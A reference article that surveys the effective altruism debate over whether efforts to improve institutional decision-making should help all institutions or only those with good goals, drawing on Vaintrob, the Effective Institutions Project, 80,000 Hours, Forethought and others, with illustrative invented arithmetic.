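# Value-neutral versus value-aligned improvement of institutional decision-making

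## What is being improved, and how the dispute arose

Improving institutional decision-making is the attempt to do good by helping governments, companies, foundations and other organisations reason and decide better. Its methods include training officials to make forecasts, setting up prediction markets (in which people bet on future events, and the prices reflect how likely the bettors think those events are) and changing voting rules. It became a named cause within effective altruism, which the Global Priorities Institute (2019) described as a movement that puts research and money into doing good as effectively as possible. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that we should do mainly what would be best for the very long-run future, since far more beings may live then than live now.

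People who favour improving institutional decision-making disagree about whether an institution's goals should matter to those who help it. Better forecasts help a health ministry order the right number of vaccines, but they also help a cigarette company find new customers. Value-neutral improvement means improving decisions without choosing institutions by their goals or trying to change those goals. Value-aligned improvement covers any approach that takes goals into account. One kind is selective improvement, which helps only institutions whose goals are already good. Another is goal change, which tries to bring an institution's goals closer to the general good.

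### Institutions, decision quality and value alignment

In 2021, the Effective Institutions Project adopted a definition of an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually with some legal entity around it. A town's school board and a supermarket chain both fit this definition, but "the media" does not, because no single organisation makes decisions for it.

Decision quality is how well an institution's way of deciding serves its own goals, whatever those are. A bus company that wants full buses has better decision quality if it counts its passengers before redrawing the routes than if it copies last year's timetable. The Effective Institutions Project applies the term to the process, not the result, because luck affects results. The careful bus company may still lose riders when a factory on its best route closes. The project assesses a process by whether the people inside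 the institution actually pursue its stated goals, spend the most attention on the decisions that matter most, consider enough promising options, and make accurate predictions.

Value alignment is how far the goals an institution acts on agree with the general good. A bakery chain that pursues only profit may still be fairly well aligned, since it makes its money by feeding people. Alignment can also be negative, as with an organisation whose whole purpose is to open giant factory farms. When a charity has an admirable mission statement but its managers mostly want to keep their access to power, the Effective Institutions Project suggests treating what the managers pursue as the charity's real goal.

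"The general good" is contested, and the project did not try to settle what it means. Its framework lets users choose different ends, and the project tried two, near-term wellbeing and a lower risk of existential catastrophe (an event that would permanently and drastically reduce how good the future could be). The choice of end can change how an institution is judged. A company that makes people richer this decade while developing a dangerous technology might look well aligned by the first measure and badly aligned by the second.

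The line between quality and alignment is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In 2020 Moss, Clayton and Green drew on decades of work by decision professionals to list six components of a good decision, one of which was "defining goals and values". So a consultant who only wants to improve a ministry's procedures will at some point ask the minister what the ministry is trying to achieve. Most writers in this debate count clarifying goals, and getting the staff to pursue them, as part of decision quality, and treat moving those goals towards the good of everyone as alignment, though in practice the same meeting could do both.

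### From a career guide to a working group

The cause began in 2017, when 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published Jess Whittlestone's profile of the problem, *Improving institutional decision-making*. Whittlestone (2017) argued that governments still make decisions in much the way they did before the two world wars, while the worst outcomes they now have to prevent are several orders of magnitude larger.

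80,000 Hours announced the profile in *New problem profile*, which opened with the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Intelligence analysts had called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this as near certainty, although the phrase could as easily have meant 70 or 80 per cent, and nobody worked through what would follow if the estimate was wrong. Fixing this sort of failure was attractive because a government that handles probabilities better should handle many problems better, including ones nobody has noticed yet.

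The example is slightly awkward, though, because some people think, as the announcement itself mentions, that the United States had already decided to invade and that this decision influenced the intelligence rather than the reverse. If they are right, clearer probabilities might have changed very little.

Interest grew slowly after that. Enthusiasts held a first official meetup in London in 2019, and in December 2020 Ian David Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced a volunteer working group to give the field more structure. Moss and colleagues admitted that the cause could seem vague and that nobody had yet shown that outsiders could reliably improve institutions at scale. Their working definition was to raise both the technical quality and the "EA alignment" (EA is short for effective altruism) of the most important decisions made by the world's most important decision-making bodies.

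In the spring of 2021 the group asked people in and around effective altruism what they thought belonged to the field, and 74 answered. They rated nine broad areas and the 67 narrower topics within them. Everyone who rated the governance, leadership and culture of whole institutions put it at least somewhat in scope. Only 62 per cent said the same of the area that covered setting goals and strategies for reaching them, with 27 per cent calling it mostly out of scope and 23 per cent fully in. Nearly all of the resistance was to the goals. Within that area, 96 per cent put strategic planning at least somewhat in scope, while no topic closer to goals, such as ethics, got more than about 60 per cent. Among people who said they worked in a related field, 77 per cent put the area as a whole at least somewhat in scope, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

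The survey also asked for comments on the working definition, and 43 people gave them. A large majority disliked the wording about effective altruism alignment. Most often they worried that it might make outsiders suspicious of a group that announced it wanted to align institutions with its own ideology. Several went further and argued that the work should follow the institutions' own preferences. Others thought alignment was not what this field was best placed to offer.

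I think we would need more evidence before reading this as support for value neutrality.

The most common complaint was about wording, and a person can dislike the phrase while caring a good deal about which institutions get help. The group also had few respondents and recruited them largely through its own channels.

By August 2021 the working group had become the Effective Institutions Project, and its new framework kept both aims but treated them as separate paths. An institution's goals can become more altruistic, or the institution can get better at reaching the goals it has. Because the second path takes the goals as given, the project warned against improvements that benefit an institution but harm the world. When the project restated the two paths in March 2022, it described the second as helping a "well-intentioned institution" to achieve its goals, which makes the path selective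 rather than value-neutral.

### Vaintrob's essay

Lizka Vaintrob, then a visiting fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, named the two approaches in September 2021. Vaintrob had been studying prediction markets, wanted a way to judge whether supporting them did any good, and found that people who all claimed to be improving institutional decision-making meant incompatible things by it. *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Vaintrob, 2021) separated "value-neutral" work from "value-oriented" work, which this report calls value-aligned.

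Vaintrob classed the 80,000 Hours profile, as it then stood, as value-neutral because it did not mention changing the aims of the institutions to be improved. Vaintrob also put the Center for Election Science in this category, since it campaigns for better voting methods without trying to change voters' values. Proposals to make governments weigh the interests of future generations counted as value-aligned. Vaintrob favoured taking goals into account, though with many hedges.

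The 80,000 Hours profile has since changed. The current version, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, still recommends the work, but with less confidence than 80,000 Hours has in its other recommendations. Its examples now include commissioners for future generations and company structures that keep profit from overriding a mission, both of which concern institutions' goals. It also refers readers to Vaintrob's essay. The disagreement has moved on to newer tools. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) discusses the worry that AI systems for forecasting and negotiation will help harmful users as well as good ones.

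### The arithmetic of a general improvement

Vaintrob's essay also contains a formula, offered as a very rough one:

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

A chart can show each institution as a point, with decision quality on the horizontal axis and value alignment on the vertical axis. The area of the rectangle between that point and the origin represents the good the institution does, or the harm if the point is below the horizontal axis. Because this area is decision quality multiplied by value alignment, better decisions do a lot of good in an institution with excellent goals, make almost no difference in one with neutral goals, and do harm in one with bad goals.

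Vaintrob mostly considers one institution at a time, though a footnote gives the overall aim as a larger sum of all these signed areas. The next step is this reference's own arithmetic and not Vaintrob's. Take power as the main "other factor", and hold power and goals fixed. Then

total gain = the sum, over all institutions, of power × alignment × rise in decision quality

Suppose there are four institutions. A, B and C each have a power of 1, with alignments of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. D has a power of 3 and is harmful, with an alignment of −0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure alignment this precisely, but they show how the sum behaves.

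| Institution | Power | Alignment | Effect if all four gain 0.1 | Effect if D gains only 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| D | 3 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Total | | | −0.05 | +0.025 |

Three of the four institutions have good goals, and the plain average of the four alignments is positive, at 0.125. An improvement that reaches all of them equally still does net harm, because D has half of all the power. With a power of 2 instead of 3, D would exactly cancel the other three. Predicting the effect of such an improvement therefore requires knowing how alignment is spread among the powerful institutions, not just that most institutions have good goals. A few institutions may matter far more than the rest. In its 2022 study of 41 major institutions, the Effective Institutions Project estimated that the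 top ten held over 70 per cent of the opportunity to reduce existential risk by improving institutions. That estimate was very rough, based on some 250 to 300 hours of work, and it concerns opportunities for reformers rather than power.

The total in the last column of the table depends on who adopts the improvement. The only change to D is that it adopts half as much of the new method as the others do, which makes the total positive. The total stays positive as long as D gains less than two-thirds of what the others gain, or about 0.067 when they gain 0.1.

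Both columns assume that D's goals stay the same, but they may change. Suppose D's decision quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and, as its members reason better, they also come to see some of the damage they do, so that its alignment moves from −0.5 to −0.4. D's harm then falls from 0.75 to 0.72, although D has become more capable. With the 0.10 gain from the other three, the total gain is 0.13. A fairly small shift in goals more than offsets the original loss, so it matters a great deal whether better reasoning changes goals at all. A shift in the other direction would likewise make things worse.

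The sum also treats the four institutions as independent, but real institutions compete. If A and D sell to the same customers, a better-run A may take business from D, and D's power will not stay at 3. Power is also hard to hold fixed because organisations that decide well tend to grow. Between rivals, one side's improvement can also change what the other side does. A government that learns its neighbour has become better at planning for war may start to arm, and then neither government's gain can be worked out from its own row of the table.

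## The case for improving institutions in general

Better decisions on both sides of a rivalry can prevent a war. Suppose two governments dispute a province worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 20 by fighting over it. With even chances of winning, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 30. But if each wrongly believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, both will hold out for at least 60, and no division of 100 can give them that. An accurate forecast that both governments trust would make a deal possible again, even if neither government's values changed.

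The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often choose war over a less destructive settlement because they have trouble sharing information or making promises the other side can rely on. Zershaaneh Qureshi cites Fearon in a September 2025 article for 80,000 Hours on AI tools for decision-making, which is the main current statement of the case for improving institutions in general. Most of the article's reasoning would apply just as well to a forecasting course or a better-run committee.

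The strongest form of the value-neutral position is that helping all institutions make better decisions does more good than harm, even though some of them are seriously harmful, and that nobody needs to sort them by their goals first.

### Harm without bad intentions

Qureshi's examples of bad decisions include institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades, the weak response to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side came to regret. In Qureshi's account, people mostly choose badly because they misread the situation, fail to foresee the consequences, or miss an arrangement that would be better for everyone. Fact-checkers and forecasting systems could correct mistakes about the world. Negotiation tools could test a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one, and monitoring systems could check that the parties keep to it. The two governments in the example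 might need all of these tools, because even with accurate odds, neither will sign a treaty it expects the other to break.

If most harm happens this way, an institution's goals matter less than they seem to, because the institution would have avoided the harm if it had understood the situation or found a better deal. Qureshi treats this as a reasonable assumption and does not claim anyone has measured it.

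The assumption also has to cover cases like Qureshi's example of a company that pollutes a river, even though the company may know exactly what it is pouring into the water. The pollution is a failure of coordination only if the company and the people downstream missed a bargain that would have benefited both. Such a bargain might exist if clean water is worth more to those people than the company saves by polluting. A negotiation tool could help them find it, but could not do much for the fish or for children born fifty years later, because neither can take part in the negotiation.

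Vaintrob's essay suggested that a few activities might do an overwhelming amount of harm, such as the farming industry and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous. A reader commented that animal suffering and the risk of a catastrophe are side effects that these institutions don't need to achieve their goals, so better decisions should reduce them. This seems right for laboratories, which would be badly harmed if a virus escaped and so have their own reasons to prevent that once they see the danger. The argument is much weaker for farms, because a chicken company that gets better at making money may find that smaller cages increase its profits, and the birds' suffering does not reduce them.

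### The reply to the misuse objection

The misuse objection, as Qureshi states it, is that people who understand the world better and coordinate better will usually get more of what they want, and some people want things that hurt others. A group with better forecasts or negotiating tools than its rivals could gain an illegitimate advantage and, in an extreme case, seize power.

The reply begins with a guess that "actors with genuinely malicious intentions are just not that common". If most people mean reasonably well and most harm comes from failures that these tools would correct, the tools should prevent bad outcomes more often than they cause them. In a footnote, Qureshi adds Eric Drexler's argument that even people with competing interests could choose cooperation over conflict if they expect AI to make everyone much richer. That is plausible for food and housing but less convincing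 for military dominance, since two countries cannot both be the strongest, however rich they get.

Even if malice is rare, that is not enough to support the reply, because the damage also depends on how powerful the malicious actors are, and plenty of harm requires no malice. A moneylender who charges ruinous rates may know that the borrowers will suffer, even if he doesn't want them to. The reply therefore depends mostly on the claim that harm usually comes from misunderstanding or failed coordination.

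Qureshi concedes that the reply is a generalisation that will not hold for every tool, and that people who build one should ask whether it might favour harmful uses and get help answering this difficult question. Another footnote cites Vitalik Buterin, who points out that a particular step towards more coordination can make things worse, even though universal coordination is much better than everyone acting alone. For example, if all the bakers in a town get a tool for reaching agreements and their customers do not, the bakers can agree to raise the price of bread.

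Much of Qureshi's argument comes from *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Forethought shares Qureshi's worry that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain and keep power. It also warns about tools that let people bind themselves to future actions. Someone who can make a completely credible threat can more easily extort others, and rivals may then race to make their threats first.

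Whatever the users' intentions, work on forecasting could also make AI systems better at planning, and 80,000 Hours thinks that AI systems that excel at planning might disempower humans. Qureshi therefore recommends only that perhaps a few hundred more people work in the area, and that they favour tools that are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones, or that are hard to misuse. Following this advice is not strictly value-neutral, because it involves choosing tools by the goals they will serve, but it does not require choosing between institutions.

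### Self-interest that helps other people

Institutions can also do good without meaning to, like the bakery chain that feeds people for profit, and they may do more of it as they get better at making money. Vaintrob grants that this makes the value-neutral position plausible. Institutions exist to benefit somebody, they rarely prioritize hurting anyone, and many add to economic growth while pursuing private aims. Richer countries also tend to have better health.

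Vaintrob's best guess was that institutions are at least slightly well aligned on average. The essay included a hand-drawn sketch of how their alignment might be distributed, and one reader estimated by eye that it put nearly 30 per cent of them on the harmful side. The reader's own guess was about 10 per cent, which Vaintrob said was probably right. Neither had any data, so these figures are mainly useful as the starting guesses of two people who had thought about the question. They also count all institutions equally, regardless of their power.

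The reader who thought of animal suffering as a side effect also argued that a company can only keep making money if humanity survives, so making it better at pursuing its aims should make it more careful about catastrophes. This is a reason for some optimism. But even with an accurate forecast of the risk, a company in a competitive industry may accept a small chance of disaster for a large profit, because it would keep most of the profit while the rest of the world bore most of the loss.

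### Clearer thinking all round

Some benefits of better decisions reach people outside the institution. Vaintrob gives the example of a government that cuts redundant procedures, which makes its decisions easier for the public to follow, so voters are better informed at the next election. In another example, several technology companies start holding post-mortems, in which staff review a decision to see what went wrong. They learn things that are useful elsewhere, and if the habit spreads, people may come to expect public figures to review their decisions too. A commenter suggested that steelmanning, which means answering the best version of an opponent's argument, could have a similar effect if it became normal in public debate.

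If the benefits arise this way, helping only selected institutions would miss many of them, because a norm is most useful when nearly everyone follows it. Another commenter, who had advised the British government on severe risks, objected to Vaintrob's preference for predictable effects. The commenter argued that institutions are worth improving largely because the future is so hard to predict.

Forethought also argues that improvements build on each other, because people with good information and reasoning tools can more easily tell which new tools are worth having. Its historical examples are the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment. AI could speed this up by making claims easy to check and by spreading knowledge beyond the specialist communities where it now tends to stay. If so, an early improvement that looks small could matter a great deal later.

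Forethought recognises that the same process can run in reverse. Cults often get their members to cut off friends and relatives who might correct them, which leaves the members with fewer ways of noticing that something is wrong. A general push for AI tools could start either process, depending on whether the tools are good. Forethought also leaves open whether the greater need is to improve everyone's reasoning or that of the people who already think most clearly. This gap is awkward for the value-neutral position, which relies on the benefits being widespread.

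Vaintrob found this line of argument intuitively appealing but too vague to be a main reason for supporting the cause. That seems fair of the 2021 version, which did not explain why the benefits would grow. Forethought has since offered an explanation but did not measure how strong the effect is.

### Tools in many hands

Powerful organisations will probably get good tools whether or not anyone helps them. Qureshi therefore treats the risk of misuse as a reason to share tools widely. If the most powerful actors will have better technology than everyone else by default, a reformer who withholds a forecasting tool mainly deprives the others of it. Spreading such tools, and equipping key institutions to use them, could stop any single group from gaining a dangerous lead.

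Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes what wide access might look like. Anyone could ask a question about the future and get a forecast as good as one from the best human forecasters. They could run hundreds of simulations of a situation to explore how it might develop under different choices. They could also click on a politician's statement and see an analysis of the politician's likely motives, assembled from public sources. Large organisations and state intelligence agencies can already pay for analysis like this, but most other people cannot, so cheap versions would reduce an advantage the powerful now have.

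*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a deliberately one-sided note written in half an hour, describes how better public understanding could protect a democracy. A leader who wants to take power by winning a referendum or a majority in parliament needs many people to support something that is bad for them. If those people understood their own interests, they would refuse, and courts and legislatures, which respond to public opinion, would find it easier to resist too. The note acknowledges that understanding is not always enough. An executive may be strong enough to present the public with a fait accompli, or may make a deal with powerful companies behind the public's back.

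Wide access to good analytical tools seems to help most when the powerful depend on other people's ignorance. A plan that needs secrecy is harder to carry out when every journalist has these tools. A government that already commands the army and the police loses much less from wide access, and the same tools may help it use those forces.

Access may also be narrower than its supporters hope. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest actors will have the best ones and could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought still guesses that the overall effect will be good, but says people should revisit this judgement. The argument from wide access therefore supports improving the tools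 only if somebody also makes sure that weaker parties get them, which Qureshi agrees may take dedicated effort.

### The profile on key institutions

In its other article on the subject, the profile on key institutions, 80,000 Hours says much less about misuse. It considers four objections:

- It is unclear which interventions are best, and the market may supply some of them anyway.
- People may do more good by working directly on a pressing problem.
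- Institutions are hard to change.
- There may be better ways to help the world solve its problems, such as research into which problems matter most.

The list does not include the danger of strengthening harmful actors, although the Effective Institutions Project had warned in 2021 that a better-run institution could do more harm to the world. ardenlk also did not mention this danger when explaining an update to the profile in *ardenlk's shortform*. The stated reasons were that the old version was confusing, out of date and too confident about a few methods.

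The omission matters because the jobs that 80,000 Hours suggests include work on intelligence, national security and defence in "any major government", though the examples are American and British. The profile also names IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence services, as probably the biggest funder of research in the field. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran in 2011, and the team's project has since become a company that trains other organisations. 80,000 Hours says that better decisions could make a war between great powers less likely, which may well be why it recommends this work. It does not discuss what would happen if only one side improved, and readers who want to pursue that question have to follow the link to Vaintrob's essay at the end.

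Someone who co-wrote the Effective Institutions Project's framework, apparently Ian David Moss, offered a more charitable reading of Whittlestone's original profile in a comment on Vaintrob's essay. Whittlestone had repeatedly stressed institutions that work on "important problems", which Moss took to mean problems that are important for society as a whole. On that reading, the profile implicitly selects institutions by their value to the world. Vaintrob agreed and accepted that the profile was not value-neutral.

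This conclusion may be premature, because choosing institutions that work on important problems is different from choosing institutions with good goals. A defence ministry, for example, works on an important problem even if its country is planning to invade a neighbour.

Moss had also claimed that hardly anyone in effective altruism really holds the value-neutral position, but withdrew the claim after seeing that Vaintrob's category included general research on forecasting and probability. Most of the position's practical support is probably for this kind of research, since many people who wouldn't offer to advise just any government will publish a forecasting method that any government can use.

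### Serving an institution's own mandate

Some people who want advisers to respect an institution's own preferences are concerned with who has the right to choose the goals, rather than with which approach gives better results. When an adviser helps a health ministry meet the targets that parliament has set, the decision about what matters stays with people whom voters can remove. An adviser who quietly steers the ministry towards a different aim takes a share in that decision without anyone's permission. This objection applies even if the adviser's goals are better than the ministry's, and it is especially strong when the advisers belong to a small movement with unusual views about the far future.

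Neutrality also makes it easier to get institutions to listen. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that institutions often resist new methods, and suggests that reformers may succeed if they can show that a technique will help decision-makers achieve "the objectives they care about". Decision-makers have less reason to listen to an adviser who wants to replace those objectives.

The strength of this argument depends on where the institution's mandate comes from. An elected government has a much better claim to an adviser's deference than a military junta. A company's owners can authorise an adviser to serve them, but they cannot consent on behalf of the people the company harms. The argument also applies more strongly against goal change than against selective improvement, because an adviser who turns down a contract with an arms dealer imposes nothing on the dealer.

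An institution's own mandate can also be hard to identify. In the same comment on Vaintrob's essay, Moss described a typical private health insurer in the United States, which in theory serves the health of millions of patients but in practice uses predatory methods to grow and to enrich the people who control it. An adviser who held the insurer to its stated purpose would not be imposing private values, yet Vaintrob would count the result as better value alignment, not better decision quality.

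### Is approval voting neutral?

Voting reform looks like a good example of legitimate, value-neutral work. Under approval voting, which the Center for Election Science promotes, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 60 want better buses and 40 want a motorway. Two candidates for mayor support the buses and one supports the motorway. If each person has only one vote, the bus supporters may split 32 to 28, and the motorway candidate would win with 40. Under approval voting, the bus supporters can vote for both of their candidates. If most of them do, each candidate could get close to 60 votes and one would become mayor, without any voter having to change their mind about transport.

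The commenter who had advised the British government nevertheless disagreed with Vaintrob that this work was value-neutral, and thought that aligning a government with its voters' interests improved its values. Someone else replied by asking whether reflecting the voters wasn't simply the point of representative democracy.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas about which institution the reform improves. Approval voting can accurately be described either as giving the electorate a better method for reaching goals that voters already have, or as changing the town government's goal from a motorway to buses.

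Moss doubted the example for a different reason. Democracy rests on the idea that no citizen's values should count for more than another's, and Moss saw similar roots in effective altruism's impartial concern for everyone's welfare. A campaign to make votes count more fairly therefore begins from a moral commitment, even if nearly everyone involved shares it. Vaintrob answered that fairness between voters does not guarantee good results for everyone else. Voters may be too nationalistic, undervalue some groups' rights, and care little about animals or future people, and a voting system that reflects their wishes more accurately will reflect these attitudes too.

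Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes, Vaintrob's colleagues at Rethink Priorities, tried to judge democratic reforms by their effect on the long-term future. They scored features of democracy out of 10 for how far reformers should maximise them. Voters' competence got 10, accuracy (how well the method of choosing representatives reflects what people want) got 8, and governments' responsiveness got 6. Accuracy scored well largely because it seemed to lower the risks of authoritarianism and of war between great powers. This supports voting reform, but a strictly neutral adviser could not use the argument because it depends on a view about which results elections ought to produce.

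## The case for helping only institutions with good goals

An adviser who gives up neutrality can keep the same methods and change only whom they help. For example, they might run a forecasting course for a health ministry but refuse to run it for a cigarette company.

Vaintrob's argument for selective improvement starts from the formula that multiplies value alignment by decision quality. Reformers who ignore institutions' goals have to show that the extra good from the benign institutions outweighs the extra harm from the rest, and Vaintrob knew of no analysis that settled this. They can avoid the problem by leaving out the harmful institutions. In the invented example with four institutions, leaving out D turns a net harm of 0.05 into a gain of 0.10.

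The same arithmetic applies when choosing among good institutions. For an institution E with a power of 5 and an alignment of only 0.2, raising decision quality by 0.1 does 0.10 of good, compared with 0.06 for A, whose goals are much better. So the best institution to help may well be a powerful one whose goals are only mildly good.

Vaintrob asked only that anyone who proposes to improve institutions either say that the project targets those with good goals or explain how it would improve goals as well as decisions.

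### Outlasting the competition

Selective help might also change which institutions survive. Vaintrob imagines three companies that make meat alternatives and compete for the same market. If only the company that does the least environmental damage gets help making better decisions, it may outlast the other two. The same could be true of two media organisations with the same audience or, on a much larger scale, two governments in an economic or military contest, where the winner's culture might persist for a very long time.

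These effects could be enormous, but Vaintrob doubted that anyone could predict even whether they would be good or bad. Suppose two companies share a market, and each customer does 3 units of good by buying from the cleaner company and 1 by buying from the other. An adviser who moves ten customers to the cleaner company gains 20 units, but one who mistakes which company is cleaner loses 20. The expected gain is 16 units if the adviser is 90 per cent sure which is cleaner, and only 2 if the adviser is 55 per cent sure.

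Vaintrob guessed that confidence falls as the stakes rise. People can compare two food companies reasonably well, but they would find it much harder to say which of two governments should dominate the next century, and survival would matter most in that case.

Ian David Moss pointed out in a comment on the essay that institutions with bad goals may have fewer scruples about how they gain influence, so good ones may start at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is a reason to help the good institutions, but it also means a small improvement may not be enough to save them.

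### Benevolence, intelligence and power

More than a year before Vaintrob's essay, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, had worked out a more detailed rule for deciding whom to help. It applies to any actor, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and it uses three terms in slightly unusual senses:

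- Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values agree with the aim of improving the long-term future.
- Intelligence is any intellectual ability or factual belief that helps the actor make and carry out plans that serve its own values, such as skill at forecasting or knowledge of biology.
- Power is anything else that helps the actor carry out its plans, such as money, political office, persuasiveness or physical force.

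Benevolence is therefore value alignment with one particular idea of the general good, and decision quality falls mostly under intelligence. A person who campaigns against nuclear power for the sake of future generations may be as benevolent as someone who works to prevent pandemics. If the campaign is a mistake, Aird and Shovelain would attribute it to a lack of intelligence, which for them can mean having the wrong information.

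They explain benevolence, intelligence and power with a story about an island, where all that matters is that a group of people reaches a forest and avoids a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to get everyone to the forest. An intelligent leader knows where it is, and a powerful one can persuade the group to come and has the food and stamina for the journey. If a benevolent leader has mixed up the forest and the lava, a better map will make them turn round, but more food and a more persuasive voice will get everyone to the lava sooner.

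This is why Aird and Shovelain consider it safest to raise benevolence, riskier to raise intelligence and riskiest to raise power. Better values very rarely make things worse, even in an actor who is weak or badly informed. More intelligence helps well-meaning actors correct their plans but also helps ill-meaning actors carry theirs out. More power does good only if the actor already has good values and a sensible plan. Their example is a policymaker who cares about all countries and generations but thinks the best way to help them is to speed up technological development as much as possible. Teaching this person about the risks of new technologies would probably do good, while helping them into higher office might do harm.

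The ranking is less clear for institutions, because intelligence and power tend to produce each other. Aird and Shovelain mention that a rich foundation can hire analysts to make better plans, and that organisations that decide well tend to grow. A reformer who thinks they are only improving an institution's judgement may find a few years later that they have also made it powerful.

#### A threshold that moves

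The benevolence threshold is the level of good intent below which making an actor more capable does more harm than good. Aird and Shovelain do not claim to know where the threshold is, and they think it depends on what the actor is learning. For example, an authoritarian government might be entirely self-interested but not sadistic. Teaching it about global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, could be safe even if teaching it biotechnology would be dangerous.

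Vaintrob's formula can't account for this, because it describes all of an institution's goals with a single number, and the threshold is always zero. But a government has many goals. It may run good hospitals and also a secret programme to develop germ weapons, and still do more good than harm. A course in hospital management would help the hospitals, while a course in virology might mostly help the weapons programme. The government can then be above the threshold for one course and below it for the other, so an adviser has to ask what the institution would do with the specific help being offered.

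The threshold for good goals can also be very high. Aird and Shovelain say it may be bad to give information about emerging technologies to "somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted policymakers". Applied strictly, this would rule out helping nearly every government, since voters expect their government to put them first. The Effective Institutions Project observed that no one can reasonably expect a country's military to care about foreigners as much as about its own citizens. A selective reformer who works with governments will have to accept some nationalism and decide where to set the limit.

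Informing a more powerful actor does more good if its values are good enough, and more harm if they are not. Reformers most want to reach powerful institutions, which are also where a mistake about goals does the most harm. Carl Shulman commented that some practices, such as reproducible science, give more power to people who are right, which would make the choice of recipient less important.

### How better decisions might backfire

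Dawn Drescher had begun developing a project to help groups build probabilistic models together in areas with little data, and wanted to know whether its success would be good. Drescher's first intuition was that the goal was "about as robustly positive as it gets". In *How might better collective decision-making backfire?*, Drescher (2020) put the question to others in effective altruism and contributed several answers.

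One of Drescher's own answers was that unscrupulous people might gain more from such a tool than others would. They can use any method to reach a goal, whereas scrupulous people can use only ethical, legal and cooperative ones, so unscrupulous people should find any goal at least as easy to reach.

Unscrupulous people have an advantage even without the tool, because they have more options. The tool increases that advantage only if it helps them use the extra options. Suppose an honest builder has two ways of bidding for a contract, worth 4 and 6 to him, and a dishonest builder has the same two plus bribery, worth 9. If both choose at random, the honest builder can expect 5 and the dishonest one about 6.3. If a tool lets each find his best option, the honest builder gets 6 and the dishonest one 9, which are gains of 1 and about 2.7. But bribery is an obvious idea, and if the dishonest builder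 was going to pay the bribe anyway, he gains nothing from the tool while his rival still gains 1. The argument is therefore most worrying where the harmful options are difficult to find or carry out, as with a new kind of weapon or fraud.

Drescher gave three reasons to be less concerned about this. Unscrupulous people often want things that the law forbids, and the police will obstruct them. A collaborative tool works better when more people use it, but a conspiracy that brings in more people is more likely to include someone who reveals it. And a narcissistic leader may refuse to adopt a system that lets subordinates test the leader's opinions.

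The strength of all three points depends on the institution. The police are not much help against a harmful government that controls them, or against a company whose business is legal, like a factory farm. Drescher noted that some terrorist cells may not worry much about whistleblowers, and that a leader might welcome a collaborative system if it made it harder for individual dissenters to test their own views. The three points seem strongest for a criminal group in a country with decent courts, but most institutional harm probably comes from elsewhere.

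As a remedy, Drescher suggested that a developer could market the system mainly to charities, social enterprises, public-interest research institutes and democratic governments. Drescher expected this to shift power only slightly towards benevolent people, since others would still hear about the tools and some malevolent people work in charities. A developer could also make it difficult to keep models private, but anyone with something to hide could then run the software on their own server.

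#### Good intentions with bad effects

DonyChristie, another contributor, was more worried about groups that mean well, because people tend to commit their worst violence when they act together and believe they are doing good. A group that reasons better might act more effectively against people it hates. It might also make its members richer, leading them to eat more meat and emit more carbon dioxide. Drescher agreed that harm from well-meaning groups was a separate danger from deliberate misuse.

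Selective improvement is harder to apply to a group whose members are sincere and charitable towards their own side but cruel to others. A check only of members' sincerity would let such a group through. Reformers also have to look at whom the group leaves out of its concern, because a movement's description of its own aims will usually mention only the charity.

Drescher also quoted an argument from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that weighs against helping only selected institutions. When two rivals both get better at coercing each other, the gains tend to cancel out, but when both get better at cooperating, both benefit. If so, a tool that improves everyone's skills at once could be fairly safe even though some users are aggressive. Giving it to only one side removes the cancelling effect, which is fine only if the reformer has picked the right side and the other side doesn't respond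 badly.

Several of the answers describe harms that choosing clients by their goals would not prevent, because they could occur even if every user had excellent goals. One contributor thought that if organisations all adopt the best current practice, they will try fewer unusual ideas, and practice will improve more slowly. EdoArad worried that a tool with a subtle flaw, such as working well for numerical questions but badly for others, could spread widely before anyone noticed. Drescher suggested that a community with very accurate expectations might lose heart, because many founders need some overconfidence to begin.

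### Selecting institutions in practice

In 2021, the Effective Institutions Project tried to create a procedure for selecting institutions. One of the two models in its framework, the specific-strategy model, is for someone who already has an institution and a plan in mind, such as a funder assessing a grant application. They estimate how much good the change would do, how long it would last and how much their involvement would raise its chance of success, then consider the risks and the cost.

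The generic-strategy model is for comparing many institutions without a plan for any of them. It gives a rough upper limit on what reform could achieve. Suppose the wellbeing that depends on an agency's decisions is 1 million units in a normal year and 10 million in an extreme one, and the user expects 0.1 extreme years in the next ten. The total over the decade is 9.9 × 1 million + 0.1 × 10 million = 10.9 million. If a serious reform effort would raise the agency's performance from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale, the gain is 10% of that total, or 1.09 million units. If other reformers would have achieved half of that anyway, the effort adds about 545,000.

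The framework also includes questions about how a specific plan could make things worse. The reformers' involvement might spoil a plan that would otherwise have succeeded. A failed attempt might crowd out a better one for the next five years, or make other institutions harder to reform. Or the plan might succeed, and the institution might use its new skill to benefit its own people in ways that harm everyone else. The project asks users to estimate how likely this last outcome is and how bad it would be.

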